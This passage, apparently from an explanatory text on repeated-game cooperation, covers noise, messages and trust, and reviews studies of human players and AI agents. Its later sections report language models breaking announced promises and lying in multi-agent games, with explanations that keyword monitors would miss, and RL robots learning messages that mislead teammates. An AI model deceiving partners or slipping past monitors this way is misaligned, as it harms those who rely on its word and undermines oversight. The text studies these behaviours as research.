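Leniency raised expected payoffs when cooperation was valuable. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would do against the estimated mixture of players. With a gain of 8, tit-for-two-tats had the highest expected payoff of any strategy that people used, at 29.7, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. With a gain of 3, constant defection did best with 3.7, compared with 2.4 for tit-for-tat and 1.5 for tit-for-two-tats.

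The advantage of tit-for-two-tats over tit-for-tat was only about 2 per cent, perhaps because the games lasted about eight rounds on average, which left little time for long feuds to develop. Players might have been able to exploit this leniency. With a gain of 8, a player who defected in the first round and then used tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2 per cent more than the best cooperative strategy. By the estimates, no one did this.

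Constant defectors earned much less than most other players, yet many kept defecting. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players rarely learned what cooperation could bring because they almost never tried it. With a gain of 8 and an error rate of one in eight, 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds.

The estimated shares depend on which strategies were on the list, and the method can miss a strategy that fewer than 5 per cent of players use. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful replication by Camerer and colleagues (2016). The atlas counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, so a success isn't enough to confirm the estimated shares.

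### When players must infer actions from their payoffs

Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied people who had to infer their partners' actions. Every action took effect as chosen. In the noisy version, the computer added a random number between −24 and 24 to each player's payoff, and players saw their own payoffs but not their partners' actions.

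Before the random number was added, two cooperators got 48 each and two defectors got 25 each. A lone defector got 60 and its partner got 13. A cooperator who received more than 37 could be sure the partner had cooperated, and one who received less than 24 could be sure the partner had defected. Anything in between was ambiguous. Players also learned whether their partner's payoff was above or below a benchmark they had set, but this added little information.

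Over ten games, the 36 people with noisy payoffs cooperated 40 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the 44 people without noise. The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first round, so the difference developed as they played. Players with noisy payoffs misjudged their partner's action in about a third of ambiguous cases, and in 8 per cent of cases where they could have worked it out from their own payoff.

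Evans and Sesmero report how often players cooperated or defected after what they took to be cooperation or defection. In the text they treat these figures as response rates, but the figures are shares of all decisions and have to be converted to response rates.

| Response | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Defected after apparent cooperation | 9% | 36% |
| Cooperated after apparent defection | 14% | 15% |

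Noise made players much more willing to defect against a partner who seemed cooperative, but barely more willing to forgive one who seemed hostile. In the last three games, constant defection was the most common strategy with noise, at 38 per cent, while tit-for-tat was the most common without it, at 54 per cent.

In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, errors made people more lenient, possibly because players saw the action that took effect and knew the exact chance that it was a mistake. With noisy payoffs, a player could also expect to pass off a defection as bad luck. The experiments differed in other ways too, and Evans and Sesmero ran only seven sessions, so the comparison can't establish the reason for the different results.

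Other evidence is also mixed. Evans and Sesmero cite simulations by Ioannou (2014) in which errors in perceiving actions hurt cooperation more than errors in carrying them out. They also cite an experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) in which each player received a private signal of known accuracy about the other's action. Players cooperated about as often with these signals as when they saw each other's actions perfectly.

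### The 2017 tournament

How well a rule performs also depends on the rules it plays against. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match and 5 per cent execution noise.

Some of the strategies came from training. The experimenters started with adjustable designs, such as small neural networks and lookup tables, and tested variants against many existing strategies. They kept the variants that scored best and altered them again. By default, most of the training ran for up to 500 generations.

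In Harper and colleagues' tournament with noise, Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, which treats departures from a partner's usual rules as possible accidents, came first with a median score of 2.573 a round. It won at least three quarters of the repetitions. A neural network trained with noise came second with 2.534, and another trained strategy scored 2.515. Without noise, the Derived Belief Strategy finished twelfth, behind eleven trained strategies. With its default settings, it also didn't win at 1 per cent noise.

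A trained lookup table won without noise but didn't reach the top fifteen with noise. It chose each move using the partner's first two actions and both players' last two. Harper and colleagues suggest that two recent rounds are too few to tell accidents from probes, apologies and retaliation.

Harper and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the opponents, and that most of the training took place before the collection included the Derived Belief Strategy. Generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all finished outside the top fifteen. Hutter reports that when Wu and Axelrod earlier tested the same three rules against 63 older strategies at 1 per cent noise, the generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat did well and win-stay lose-shift did poorly.

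A strategy can also beat most of its opponents without earning a high score. Constant defection outscored its partner in an average of 157.3 of 175 matches, slightly more than any other strategy, but it wasn't among the top fifteen by score.

The trained strategies had stopped learning before the tournament began, and no strategy carried experience from one match to the next. The results therefore provide little evidence about pairs of agents that learn about each other over thousands of rounds, such as those in Mahadew and Shock (2026).

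### Matching the rule to the errors and the partners

The table gives each rule's long-run average score per round with 5 per cent execution noise and the usual payoffs. The alternating partner defects and cooperates in turn, whatever the other player does.

| Rule | Against a copy | Against a constant defector | Against an alternating partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.10 | 2.43 |
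| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.94 | 1.06 | 1.64 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one third) | 2.86 | 0.80 | 2.15 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.90 | 1.10 | 2.39 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.78 | 0.68 | 2.25 |

If both players see every executed action and follow the same rule, contrite tit-for-tat is a strong choice. It recovers almost as well as tit-for-two-tats and gives exploiters little more than tit-for-tat does. If the players may disagree about what happened, this advantage disappears, and a generous or lenient rule is safer.

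Generous tit-for-tat scores 0.30 points a round less than tit-for-tat against a constant defector, but 0.61 more against a copy of itself. If every partner is one or the other, generous tit-for-tat does better unless more than about two thirds are constant defectors.

Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It loses very little to constant defectors, but a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting can exploit it, because that partner never defects twice in a row except by accident. Without noise, the alternating partner would average 4 points per round and the tit-for-two-tats player 1.5. The rule therefore suits partners that are unlikely to look for a weakness in it.

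Win-stay lose-shift is risky with these payoffs. A constant defector playing against it earns 2.93, more than the 2.78 that another win-stay lose-shift player would earn. In a simpler version of the game, where cooperating has a fixed cost and gives the partner a fixed benefit, Kim and colleagues found that win-stay lose-shift is a best reply to itself only if the cost is at most half the benefit. Their analysis assumed that errors are very rare and covered only strategies that respond to just the last round.

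A designer who plans to run several copies of an agent should also test them against one another, because a tournament winner can do badly against itself. Hutter found this with the Axelrod library's version of the Derived Belief Strategy. Each copy learns that the other is forgiving, starts to defect, and then sees the other defect too. Au's own programs, which had different settings, cooperated well with one another in the 2005 competition.

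Hutter's solution is a program that switches between two responses. It starts with the forgiving rule described earlier, which tolerates about as many defections as noise would produce. It switches to a calculated best reply if it predicts a significantly higher payoff from that reply. It returns to the forgiving rule if the switch lowers its own payoff, or if the partner's average payoff rises significantly above 3, the reward for mutual cooperation.

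Against the library's 239 strategies, this program outscored the best earlier entries at noise levels of 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent. It gives up some points against "extortionate" partners, where the best reply gives the partner more than 3 points a round and the replying player less than 3. Hutter accepts this loss because a program that always gave its best reply would reward partners for extorting it.

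## Deciding whether agents should announce and explain their intentions

So far, South has had to infer North's intentions from its actions. If North could send messages, it could announce that it is about to send a file, or explain afterwards that the transfer failed. How useful these messages are depends on whether they arrive and whether South has reason to believe them.

### When messages may be lost

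Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that two agents with an almost perfect communication channel may cooperate no better than if they had none. His argument also works in the stag hunt.

Suppose there is a stag in the forest on half of all days, and only North can see whether it is there. When it is, the hunters earn the usual payoffs of 4 each for sharing a stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for hunting hare. When it isn't, hunting stag earns 0. If North sees the stag, its computer sends South a message. South's computer automatically confirms the message, North's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Messages are never false or late, but each has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, so nine arrive on average.

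A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. After the first message arrives, both agents know about the stag, but North doesn't know that South knows. When South's confirmation arrives, North learns that South knows, but South doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds one more level of knowledge. Because the exchange always stops at some point, the agents never reach common knowledge.

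This matters even after a dozen deliveries, because the agents' doubts at one level create doubts at the next. If South receives no message, there is a 91 per cent chance that there is no stag, so South hunts hare.

Now suppose North has seen the stag and sent a message, but has received no reply. Either its message got lost, which has a probability of *e*, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that North's own message got lost is therefore

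*e* ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1 ÷ (2 − *e*)

If 10 per cent of messages are lost, this probability is 0.526. South hunts hare if the message got lost, so South hunts stag with probability at most 0.474. Hunting stag is then worth at most 4 × 0.474 = 1.89 to North, less than the 2 it can get from hunting hare.

South faces the same problem if it has received one message and no reply to its confirmation. There is a 0.526 chance that its confirmation got lost, and in that case North hunts hare, as just shown. The same reasoning applies to a North that has received one reply, then to a South that has received two messages, and so on. At any loss rate above zero, an agent that gets no reply thinks it more likely than not that its last message got lost. As a result, neither agent hunts stag, however many messages arrive.

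Computer scientists know a similar puzzle as the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals will attack only if each is certain that the other will. Rubinstein's players don't need certainty in this version and would hunt stag if the probability of being joined were even slightly above one half, but it never gets that high.

### What Rubinstein's result depends on

The result holds only if hunting stag alone is risky enough. If a hare were worth only 1, North would prefer the stag, worth 1.89 on average, even without a reply, as long as South hunted stag whenever it received a message. Both could then hunt stag on 90 per cent of the days when there was a stag.

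The result also requires confirmations that can go on forever. If the computers send a single message and never confirm it, North knows there is a 90 per cent chance it arrived. Hunting stag is then worth 3.6 to North, and South can safely join whenever it gets the message.

| Longest exchange the computers allow | Best possible rate of shared hunts when there is a stag |
|---|---|
| 1 message | 90% |
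| 2 messages | 81% |
| 3 messages | 73% |
| No limit | 0% |

Each extra confirmation makes the agents less likely to hunt together, because they do so only if every message in the exchange arrives. A designer could instead have North send three copies of its message and ask for no reply. If losses are independent, all three copies get lost only once in a thousand times.

Finally, the agents must follow the chain of reasoning all the way, and trust each other to do the same. Suppose both work through only the first four steps. South then hunts hare if it has received no more than one message, and North does so if it has received no more than one reply. With more messages or replies than that, each assumes the other will hunt stag. They will then hunt together on 66 per cent of the days when there is a stag, and South will hunt it alone on 7 per cent. Agents with limited reasoning can therefore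 do better than perfectly rational ones. Rubinstein doubted that real players would refuse to cooperate after a long exchange, and treated his result as a paradox.

### When a receiver can believe a message

Now suppose every message arrives but may be a lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can communicate when its interests differ from the receiver's.

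For example, South might be sharing out a network connection. Only North knows what share it needs, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. South wants to give North exactly what it needs, but North wants 0.1 more. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the difference between the share North gets and the share that agent wants North to get. If South believed exact figures, North would always ask for 0.1 more than it needs, so South can't believe them.

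South can believe a vaguer message. Suppose North says "low" when it needs less than 0.3 and "high" when it needs more. South does best to give the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If North needs exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. If it needs less, it prefers 0.15, and if it needs more, it prefers 0.65. North therefore has no reason to lie. The closer the two agents' interests are, the more precise their messages can be. If North wanted 0.25 or more above its need, it couldn't communicate anything.

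A message can carry information only if senders who know different things want different responses. In a single prisoner's dilemma, every player wants its partner to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. A promise to cooperate therefore tells the partner nothing. Even when informative messages are possible, the agents may end up in a "babbling" equilibrium, in which receivers ignore all messages and senders have no reason to make them meaningful. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.)

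### How talk can prevent an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström proved that cheap talk can make an arms race very unlikely, even where one would be certain without it, if governments that always build weapons are rare enough. Talk can help even though every government wants the other to stay unarmed, which seems to make an arms race a bad case for it.

In a simplified example with three kinds of government, a government that stays unarmed while the other builds arms loses 1,000, and one that builds arms alone gains 3, minus the cost of building them.

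| Kind of government | Share | Cost of building | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2% | 1 | "peaceful" |
| Nervous | 18% | 20 | "wary" |
| Calm | 80% | 150 | "peaceful" |

Without talk, every government builds, through the unravelling described earlier. The 2 per cent that are aggressive give nervous governments a reason to build, and those two groups together give calm governments a reason too.

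When the governments can talk, both build if their announcements differ. If both say "wary", both are nervous and neither builds. If both say "peaceful", each knows the other has only a 2.4 per cent chance of being aggressive. A calm government then expects to lose just 24 by staying unarmed, so it doesn't build, but an aggressive one still does. Overall, 67 per cent of pairs stay unarmed.

No government gains by changing its announcement. A nervous government that says "wary" loses 16.4 on average. If it said "peaceful", it would lose 17.6 by building every time, or 23.6 by staying unarmed whenever the other also said "peaceful". Calm governments say "peaceful" because most others do, and aggressive ones say it because it leaves more of their victims unarmed.

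The announcements help because nervous governments identify themselves, so calm governments no longer have to fear that a peaceful-sounding partner will build out of nervousness. They don't expose the aggressive governments, which say the same thing as the calm ones. The announcements help only if both sides understand them the same way.

### When players can see each other's intentions

In the experiment by Rand and colleagues described earlier, people cooperated more when they could see what their partners had meant to do. Partners could not lie about this, because the computer displayed their actual choice. The increase was larger when the return on cooperating was lower (3 points to the partner) than when it was higher (8 points).

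At the lower return, the only equilibrium when intentions are hidden is for both players always to defect, but they can also sustain cooperation when intentions are visible. The expected scores of grim trigger players explain this difference.

Suppose two such players meet, each seeing only the other's actions, with one choice in eight reversed and a seven-in-eight chance of another round. Each expects 0.875 points a round while they cooperate. The computer leaves both choices alone in only 77 per cent of rounds, and after any other round they both defect for the rest of the game, which is worth 1 point on average. The expected total, *V*, is therefore

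*V* = 0.875 + ⅞ × (0.766*V* + 0.234 × 1) ≈ 3.27

A constant defector would earn 3.49 against a grim trigger player, so cooperating isn't worthwhile. If players could see each other's intentions, grim trigger players would ignore accidents and keep cooperating, and each would earn 7. The table gives the same totals for a third case, from the next experiment, in which cooperating gives the partner 4.

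| Partner's gain and intentions | Grim trigger against grim trigger | Constant defector against grim trigger | Grim trigger does better if its share of partners is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, hidden | 3.27 | 3.49 | No share is enough |
| 3, visible | 7.00 | 3.25 | 29% |
| 4, hidden | 6.54 | 5.32 | 57% |

(The last column assumes that all other partners always defect.)

In the groups with visible intentions, cooperation in the first round of each game rose as players gained experience, but it didn't rise significantly when intentions were hidden. Players who could see intentions also used simpler strategies, usually looking back only one round. Rand and colleagues conclude that many of the more complicated strategies people use in noisy games are attempts to work out what the partner meant.

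Even a perfect record of intentions doesn't guarantee that a partner will overlook an accident. At the lower return, an estimated 15 per cent of players used a punitive strategy, which held accidental defections against a partner and gave no credit for accidental cooperation. At the higher return, an estimated 19 per cent forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. Players responded to accidents no less in later games, and if anything more.

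### When players can only state their intentions

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, replaced the visible intention with a claim that might be false. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played with the same error rate and chance of continuing. In half the groups, each player had to send "I chose A" or "I chose B" with every choice, where A meant cooperating. Partners saw the message and the actual action together, after making their own choices, so the message could explain what had just happened but couldn't serve as a promise about the current round.

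An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), gives these cooperation rates:

| Partner's gain | First round, no messages | First round, messages | All rounds, no messages | All rounds, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |

The increase at the higher return is better established than the decrease at the lower one. At the lower return, the decrease in first-round cooperation was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.063), and the decrease over all rounds could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.313). The published abstract nevertheless states that communication reduced overall cooperation at the lower return.

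Players honestly reported their choice in 78 per cent of messages at the higher return and 68 per cent at the lower one. Almost every participant lied at least once, and in nearly all the lies, a player who had chosen to defect claimed to have cooperated.

South would care most about claims to have chosen cooperation when the partner has just seen a defection. These claims were true only 24 per cent of the time at the higher return and 8 per cent at the lower return. A high overall rate of honesty can therefore hide that most of these excuses are false.

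About 40 per cent of deliberate defections came with a claim of cooperation at both the higher and the lower return. But fewer people meant to cooperate at the lower return, so a smaller share of defections there were accidents. Based on the overall cooperation rates, a defection with no message would be an accident about 10 per cent of the time at the higher return and 4 per cent at the lower one. A claim of cooperation roughly doubled the chance in each case.

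Players seem to have noticed this. When a partner defected while claiming to cooperate, 33 per cent of players at the higher return cooperated and said so, compared with 14 per cent at the lower one. At the higher return, players forgave such a defection 52 per cent of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the round before, but only 16 per cent if the partner had also defected then while claiming to cooperate. Players forgave an admitted defection 32 per cent of the time, even if the partner had cooperated in the round before.

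### Why the effect reversed

Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages helped at the higher return because players were unsure whether enough others would cooperate. As the earlier table shows, a grim trigger player does better than a constant defector at that return only if more than 57 per cent of partners also play grim trigger. Mostly honest messages make cooperation more rewarding, which can persuade hesitant players to risk cooperating.

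At the lower return, the claim "I meant to cooperate" is not credible, because even a group of only grim trigger players couldn't sustain cooperation. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that messages may have made players more suspicious of each other. Players might also defect more because they can use messages as an excuse. In groups with messages, an estimated 17 per cent of players always defected while claiming to cooperate at the lower return, compared with 6 per cent at the higher return.

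At the lower return, cooperation rose in the earlier experiment, where the computer displayed players' intentions, but not in the later one, where players stated their own. The payoffs were the same, so the difference may be that players could trust the computer's display. The participants may also have differed, since the earlier sessions took place at Harvard, and Arechar and colleagues suspect that participants in Nottingham were less cooperative to begin with.

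Richer messages might also work better. Arechar and colleagues chose two fixed messages so they could check each for honesty, but they cite evidence that messages in people's own words often have larger effects.

### Language models that break assigned promises

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models do what they have announced. In the first, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six single-round games for groups of three to five. The experimenters wrote every announcement, including the model's own, to cover all the strategically different combinations. The model then chose its action privately.

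On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

These rates are not good measures of dishonesty. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. A model that ignored its own announcement and chose the best reply to the other players' announcements would break half its promises in the two-action games and five sixths in the others. That averages 66.7 per cent, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. The models also did not choose to make these promises, and their instructions were to maximise their own outcome.

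In the study, models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense. This suggests some restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, which may also explain the difference.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, more than half of the explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A monitor that searches for mentions of lying or betrayal would miss many of these cases. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the broken promise and not mentioned it.

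Because the other players were just announcements on a page, this experiment couldn't show how a partner reacts to a broken promise.

### Language models that lie repeatedly

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds and wrote their own announcements. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading the earlier ones, and then chose its action. The agents then saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. There was no noise, so they could see every broken promise at the end of the round. The experimenters ran each combination of models and game 20 times.

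One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. In the public goods game, agents get 5 each if they all keep all their tokens and 7.5 each if they all contribute everything.

| All five agents run on | Game | Broke announcement, first to last round | Average payoff, first to last round |
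|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Diner's dilemma | 90% to 92% | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Diner's dilemma | 100% to 21% | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Diner's dilemma | 96% to 98% | 2.96 to 3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Public goods | 97% to 5% | 5.12 to 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public goods | 100% to 8% | 5.00 to 6.07 |

Honesty and cooperation were only loosely connected. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents almost always lied, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, so they earned nearly the maximum. The Claude agents became much more honest but no more cooperative. In the public goods game, Claude agents became both more honest and more generous, while GPT agents mostly began to say truthfully that they would contribute very little.

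No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort by any player, but it broke its announcements 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where one player had to volunteer for the good of the group.

When an agent broke its announcement, it had usually already written the action it took in its private plan. In the diner's dilemma, for example, this was true of more than 96 per cent of GPT's and Llama's broken announcements. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking each agent separately what it would do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect what determined the model's choice.

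### Whether partners adjusted to the lies

Some agents adjusted their trust to how reliable the announcements were. In groups with only Claude agents, average trust in the public goods game rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as announcements became more reliable. In the GPT groups, trust stayed close to 1 throughout the diner's dilemma, where agents kept lying.

Agents running on different models adjusted less well. In a diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent playing with four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues report that these gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. They think Llama treated announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish when others promised to, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. The Llama agent did even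 worse when it announced last, after reading every promise, averaging 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents.

That explanation doesn't cover all their results. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the gap reversed, and the Llama agents averaged 4.38, which was 2.85 more than the GPT agents. A designer can't safely predict how a mixed group will behave from one pairing, or from how each model behaves with copies of itself.

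Trust scores can also rise without any increase in cooperation. Shi and colleagues describe mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents that at first promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish, and trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, though everyone still earned 2. This can't have happened in every mixed group, because a lone Claude agent among four GPT agents broke 44 per cent of its announcements over the ten rounds.

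### Choosing what the agents can tell each other

A designer can give agents no communication channel, let them state their intentions, provide records they can't falsify, or let them make binding commitments. These options differ in how much the receiver has to take on trust.

A designer can reasonably leave out a message channel when agents' statements would not be credible. To check this, the designer can compare what a cautious cooperator and a constant defector would each earn against cautious cooperators, as in the table for grim trigger. If the defector earns more even against these opponents, announcing intentions gives agents another way to deceive without giving them a reason to cooperate. Leaving out the channel also protects agents that trust messages too readily, as Llama seemed to among the GPT and Claude agents.

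Statements of intention are more promising when agents would benefit from cooperating if enough of them expected it. They are easy to add and need no outside authority. The designer should tell every agent whether announcements are binding, although Shi and colleagues leave testing whether such instructions prevent misunderstandings between models to future work. If messages can get lost, sending a few copies of one message is better than an endless chain of confirmations. Before letting agents accept excuses, the designer should measure how often excuses are true, because the overall honesty rate can be misleading.

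A verified record helps more, because it lets cooperative agents ignore real accidents without accepting false excuses. For North and South, it could be a log of their choices that neither can alter, like the one suggested earlier. North could still get around it by choosing to send every file while letting its equipment fall into disrepair.

A binding commitment changes the payoffs. Suppose North and South each leave a deposit with a third party, which pays it to the other whenever the depositor defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains at most 2, so any deposit above 2 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. If 5 per cent of actions go wrong and the deposit is 2.5, an agent that always means to cooperate pays an average of 0.125 a round for its own accidents. If its partner also means to cooperate, it receives the same average amount for the partner's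 accidents, so the deposits cost neither agent anything overall.

The third party needs a fairly accurate view of what happened and the power to take the deposit. If it misreads 5 per cent of actions, the deposit must be above 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.22, because defectors will sometimes keep it and cooperators will sometimes lose it. Where nobody can take a deposit, attaching a cost to messages may still help. Arechar and colleagues cite an experiment by Andersson and Wengström (2007) on sellers setting prices, in which free messages could harm cooperation and costly ones improved it. But cooperation between sellers means collusion, so a designer should also consider who would be harmed if the agents succeed.

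## Training agents to judge which messages to believe

So far, North and South have shared a language, so when North reports that a transfer failed, South understands the report and only has to decide whether to believe it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often start without any language. Their designer gives them a channel that carries numbers, and they have to learn what to send and how to respond while they learn the task.

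Suppose a file is on one of two servers. One agent, North, can see which, and another, South, has to choose. North sends a 0 or a 1, and both earn a point if South chooses correctly. At first they act at random. Sooner or later North happens to send 1 when the file is on the left-hand server, South happens to pick that server, and the reward makes both more likely to repeat what they did. Eventually 1 means "left", though in another run it could just as easily mean "right".

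Designers can speed this up by linking the agents' neural networks during training. Training a neural network means working backwards from a result to find which small adjustments would have improved it. If the messages are part of this calculation, it continues back from South's choice through North's message into North's network. North's training then directly accounts for how a slightly different message would have changed South's choice.

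### Why these agents believe what they receive

An agent learns to doubt messages only if doubting them would have earned it more reward during training. Suppose South also has a sensor that identifies the right server 80 per cent of the time. If North's messages are always correct in training, South does best to follow North whenever the message and the sensor disagree, so it learns to ignore the sensor. If South later meets a partner that always lies, it will still ignore the sensor and choose the wrong server every time.

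If 30 per cent of the training messages are wrong at random, the sensor is right in 63 per cent of disagreements, and South learns to follow the sensor instead. How much an agent trusts messages therefore depends on the senders and channels it encountered in training, and that level of trust may be quite wrong for the next partner.

### A self-interested agent learns to mislead

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested what happens when a trusting team meets a partner with a different goal. Each simulated robot moved around a grid, turned what it saw nearby into a list of numbers, and sent the list to the robots within range. Those robots combined the lists they received and passed the result on.

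In two of the tasks, six robots earned a reward for each cell they were the first to visit, either anywhere on the map or only on its right side. In the third, sixteen robots earned a reward for each step they spent at their own destinations, and no two could occupy the same cell.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a whole team of robots to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. They then replaced one robot with a self-interested one and trained only that robot, keeping the others' networks fixed. Training reinforced messages that led the others to act in ways that raised this robot's reward, with no instruction to deceive them. For comparison, they also trained a self-interested robot that couldn't send messages. Finally, they resumed training the rest of the team.

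The table gives the average reward per robot.

| Task | Robot | Self-interested robot silent | Self-interested robot sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole map | Team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Cover the right-hand side | Team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reach own destination | Team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
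| | Self-interested | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the self-interested robot's reward in every task. In the two coverage tasks, almost all of this gain came at the other robots' expense. All six robots together earned between 332 and 339 on the whole map, and about 265 on the right-hand side, in all three conditions. In the third task, the false messages reduced the sixteen robots' combined reward from about 438, when the self-interested robot was silent, to 171, because many of the others no longer reached their destinations.

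To check whether the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to use each message to reconstruct what its sender had seen. In their examples, the reconstructions scored 0.66 to 1 for team members, where 1 is perfect, and 0.11 to 0.32 for the self-interested robot. A low score could just mean that the robot had invented its own code. But the other robots' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong, which is stronger evidence that the messages misled them.

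The manipulation depended on competition for rewards. When a barrier gave the self-interested robot its own area, its messages did not affect any robot's performance. This fits the cheap-talk models described earlier, in which a sender has a reason to mislead only if its interests differ from the receiver's.

Once the team resumed training, its members recovered most or all of what they had lost, and the self-interested robot did worse than if it had stayed silent. However, that robot was no longer learning, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to train both sides at once. The rewards also can't show how the team adapted. Its members might have learned to ignore the liar, decode its messages, or use a new code among themselves.

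A learning agent could manipulate another through rewards as well as messages. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews systems in which agents can reward each other, and warns that an agent could use these rewards to train others into policies that harm them.

### When some agents know more than others

In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (2023), Orzan, Acar and colleagues trained every agent from the start to maximise its own reward. In their game, each player has four coins and must either keep or contribute all four. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor *f* and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

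With two players, each contributed coin returns *f*/2 to the player who gave it, so a selfish player should contribute only if *f* is above 2. When *f* is 1.5, each player does better by keeping its coins, although both do better if both contribute than if neither does. When *f* is 0.5, half of each contributed coin is lost. The factor *f* changed from round to round among 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the agents had to learn when to contribute.

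Informed agents saw the exact factor, while uncertain agents saw it with a random error added. Some uncertain agents also had a statistical model, fitted to all their observations so far, that estimated how likely each possible game was.

The table shows how often agents contributed, first without messages and then with them. In the unequal pair, only the informed agent could send messages. The uncertain agent had no statistical model, and its errors had a standard deviation of 2. In the equal pair, both agents sent messages and had the model, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5.

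| Agent | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 1.5 | *f* = 2.5 | *f* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal pair: informed agent | 0% → 9% | 1% → 17% | 100% → 89% | 100% → 90% |
| Unequal pair: uncertain agent | 17% → 95% | 36% → 96% | 61% → 97% | 80% → 97% |
| Equal pair: average of both | 0% → 18% | 16% → 65% | 76% → 92% | 98% → 99% |

Judging by the contribution rates, messages raised average earnings per agent in the equal pair from 7.67 to 8.09 coins a round. The agents gained about as much from contributing more often at 1.5, where each was tempted to keep its coins, as at 2.5, where contributing was already the better choice for each.

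In the unequal pair, the uncertain agent came to contribute almost every time, even when this wasted its money. Its average earnings fell from 7.54 to 6.86 coins, while the informed agent's rose from 7.47 to 8.66. An agent trained only to maximize its reward should have learned to ignore the informed agent's messages. But Orzan and colleagues' training method gave agents an extra incentive to let messages influence their actions, because without one, agents often never start using a communication channel. The uncertain agent's gullibility may come partly from this incentive.

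With the statistical model, the uncertain agent in the unequal pair was harder to deceive. At 0.5, messages raised its contribution rate only from 36 to 47 per cent, and over all four games they cost it about 0.1 coins a round, compared with 0.7 without the model. The model didn't protect uncertain agents in groups of three with one informed agent, where messages raised their contributions at 0.5 from 33 to 77 per cent with the model and from 32 to 54 per cent without it.

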